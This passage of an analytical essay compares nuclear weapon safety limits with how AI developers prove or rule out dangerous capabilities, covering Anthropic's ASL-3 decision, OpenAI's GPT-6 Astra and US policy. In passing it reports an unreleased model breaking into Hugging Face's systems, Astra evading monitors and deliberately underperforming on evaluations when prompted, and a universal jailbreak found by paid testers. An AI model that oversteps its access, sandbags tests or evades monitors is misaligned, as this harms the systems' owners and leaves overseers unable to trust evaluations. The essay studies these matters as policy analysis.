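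### How to claim one in a million

Nobody can confirm such limits by testing alone. By the rule of three, a claim of one failure in a million accidents would need about three million simulated accidents without a failure to support it. Wolfgang calls such systems "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use up far more parts than the laboratories will ever make for the weapons.

Sandia's engineers therefore tried to design weapons that would behave predictably even in accidents no one had foreseen. Their approach has three main principles.

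- *Isolation.* A metal barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion.
- *Incompatibility.* The switch through the barrier, called a strong link, opens only for a complicated pattern of signals that a short circuit or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks it shut for good. At Goldsboro, by contrast, an ordinary 28-volt current could turn the switch.
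- *Inoperability.* A part that the weapon needs in order to explode, called a weak link, fails before the barrier does. In a fire, for example, it melts at a lower temperature, so the bomb is already dead by the time the barrier gives way.

The claim of one in a million comes from multiplying the failure chances of separate subsystems. Weaver explains that if two safety subsystems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and with three the chance that all fail is one in a billion. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests, which is at least conceivable.

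The same multiplication misled people before Goldsboro, and it is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. If even one accident in 100,000 defeats both at once, the total risk is ten times Walske's limit, however reliable each subsystem is on its own. Weaver accepts that independence gets harder to achieve as designs become more complex. The case for the newer weapons is still much stronger than the one made to Eisenhower, because it relies on melting points and signal patterns that engineers can measure. The older weapons relied on sensors that could not tell a deliberate drop from an accidental one.

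### Always and never

The armed forces want a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never explodes otherwise, but every added safety switch could stick when someone wants to fire. The US Army resisted extra sensors on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

The case for the extra switch is stronger than this suggests. Suppose a strong link has a one in 1,000 chance of letting a stray signal through in an accident, and a one in 1,000 chance of refusing to open on a genuine order. With two independent links in a row, an accidental explosion requires both to fail, so its chance falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Either link can cause a dud, so the chance of one roughly doubles, to about two in 1,000.

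Some conflicts between safety and readiness are harder to design away. Keeping the core out of the bomb was the safest arrangement, but it made launching within minutes impossible. According to a 1959 Sandia study, readiness made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The cord at Goldsboro was also there for readiness, so that the crew could pull the pin from the cockpit.

### Two rules for an inconclusive test

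AI developers have no numbers like Walske's. Instead, they define a dangerous capability, test whether a new model has it, and use the result to decide whether to add safeguards. A company can add them once its tests show that the model has the capability, or add them unless its tests rule it out.

Waiting for proof of danger and requiring that danger be ruled out lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. But suppose a company wants stricter safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success at a dangerous task, and a trial estimates that their success rate with the model is between 0.8 and 3 times their rate without it. The trial hasn't shown that the model helps, but it hasn't ruled out a doubling either. The company would release the model with ordinary safeguards under the first rule, but add the stricter ones under the second. Small trials are often inconclusive in this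 way, as the 2025 experiment with novices in a laboratory was.

The burden of proof also affects how well a company tests. If it has to add safeguards only when danger is proven, it can avoid them by testing little. If it has to rule the danger out, poor tests leave it with the stricter safeguards, so it has a reason to pay for good ones. It may still be tempted to make its model look safe by choosing tests that the model will fail for trivial reasons, so somebody has to check that a dangerous model would have passed them.

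### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the second rule in May 2025. Its policy at the time had numbered safety levels and required the third, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the requirement also applied to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

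Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it had improved at some of the test tasks. Anthropic therefore began preparing those safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. It also noted that such tests take longer the closer a model gets to the threshold.

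Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unsure (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). It did not treat every new model this way; it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, was not close to the threshold.

The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, separate AI models screened users' requests and Claude's answers, and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods of questioning that reliably get past all such defences. They found one before the release. The company fixed the flaw, and the finder received $25,000. To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal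 because the file is very large. The company still considered itself vulnerable to attack by governments.

Anthropic still released the model, so whether it could rule out the danger affected only how the model was sold. This is a sensible use of a strict standard under the break-even rule. The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some harmless questions, and a precaution with such modest drawbacks can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. If failing to rule out the danger had meant scrapping the model, Anthropic would have had a much stronger motive to find that it had ruled the danger out.

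In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs for it, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company released Opus 4 without having fully done so. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that promise in 2024 through its normal procedure for changes, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level.

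### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

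Anthropic's recommendation for the industry puts the burden of proof on the developer, who should make "a strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to keep its own defences against the misuse of chemical and biological knowledge at least as strong as they were in 2025. But it does not commit to following all the industry recommendations unless others do, because it thinks that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay its own until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained.

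In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewritten policy broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible, but any company can apply it to its own rivals. Mengesha discusses an earlier clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without such safeguards. He approves of stating such conditions openly, but notes that this one relaxes a commitment and does nothing to limit the harm.

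### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, according to The Decoder. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

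In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It treated that as enough reason to act. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the places where it tested the model, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

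OpenAI had another reason to be careful. During a recent test, a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks afterward and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

Further tests confirmed the suspicion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and had combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI released two more models in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both also have the Critical rating.

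The rating led to several weeks' delay, tighter security and restricted access, but did not prevent release. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though other filters may stop some of those. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

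A reader can't tell from these figures whether the safeguards are good enough, because OpenAI has not published a limit to compare them with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, had already criticized the framework for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

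### A number for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that before AI companies build superintelligent AI, they should calculate the probability that people will lose control of it. He wants them to publish this figure, which he calls the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton's supposed estimate of a three-in-a-million risk of catastrophe from the first atomic test. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent.

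*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier attempt by Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show how part of such a calculation might work. It modelled a weaker AI supervising a stronger one in four simple games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. At the largest gap in ability for which the paper quotes results, the supervisor succeeded at most 52 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how well such games represent the control of a real system, so getting from these results to the 90 per cent figure relies mostly on judgement.

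If companies published their calculations, outsiders could compare their assumptions. But a company could call almost any result acceptable unless it had set a limit beforehand, as Compton supposedly did.

AI companies can't simply adopt Walske's limit of one in a million per accident, because it suits a loss of roughly one city. For a bomb that would kill 100,000 people, that limit allows 0.1 expected deaths per accident. To allow no more than that from something that could kill all 8.2 billion people, the limit would have to be about one in 82 billion. No safety argument about AI comes close to supporting that figure, so a regulator would have to accept a much higher expected loss, prohibit the technology, or set the limit on something easier to measure.

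### Who has to convince whom

American AI policy in 2026 assigns the burden of proof inconsistently. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so formally nobody has to prove anything. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company can't know what it has to show, because the government has not published a standard.

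Anthropic has circulated a draft law in Congress that would put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential text in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

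A good argument for involving a court is that officials would have to present evidence and explain themselves, which they did not have to do in June. But requiring an "imminent" danger sets a very demanding standard when experts can neither demonstrate the danger nor rule it out. The evidence about Claude Opus 4 could not have met that standard, since Anthropic itself had not determined that the model was dangerous. The company would have been free to release the model without any of the safeguards that its own policy then required.

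By contrast, Anthropic's decision of 30 November did not require anyone outside the company to prove a danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders cannot check when these improvements are sufficient.

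| Arrangement | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Walske's limits, 1968 | Weapon designers: an accidental explosion is improbable enough | A new design fails the standard |
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | The company, to itself: the model is well below the threshold | Release with stricter safeguards |
| Federal framework, 2026 | No published standard | Release, unless officials intervene |
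| Anthropic's draft bill | The government, to a court: catastrophe is imminent | Release |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The company, to itself: security and alignment are good enough | Training waits |

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped. But the estimate doesn't measure any safety gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

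### The case against ruling out

A developer may never be able to rule out a capability, because a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than anyone can test. The tests are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Anthropic expects models to get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

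These objections to demanding certainty are decisive, but Walske didn't demand it either. "Sufficiently far below the threshold" can work as a standard if the company states in advance how far is sufficient and how good the tests must be. But as a model's capabilities grow, the developer can no longer say "it can't do this" and has to argue instead that the model won't do it or that the safeguards will stop it. Sandia's engineers could support that kind of argument with the melting point of a weak link. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and they have no component whose failure they can predict so well.

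Requiring developers to rule out a danger can also have drawbacks. Astra's ability to find software flaws is useful to the people who repair them, and OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. If every new model gets the highest rating, people can no longer use the rating to identify which models need special care. These drawbacks are a reason not to trigger drastic measures on weak evidence, but they count much less against safeguards that impose little burden, or against restrictions that a company lifts once better tests come in, as Anthropic said it might do for Opus 4.

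The most serious weakness is that companies judge themselves. Perrigo notes that a company that breaks such a policy faces no penalty except damage to its reputation. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as risky. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the company has removed important information from a report on a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

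Insiders do sometimes find problems that outsiders can't. In 1968 Sandia set up its own safety group, which heated and crushed the laboratory's components. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers showed managers and Pentagon officials a room full of burned boards, but they could not get anyone to replace the older weapons. A review in the 1970s found that nobody could calculate how unsafe those weapons were in some accidents. Senior officials decided that further studies were enough, since no bomb had yet gone off by accident. In 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter, only about half of the American stockpile had the new safeguards.
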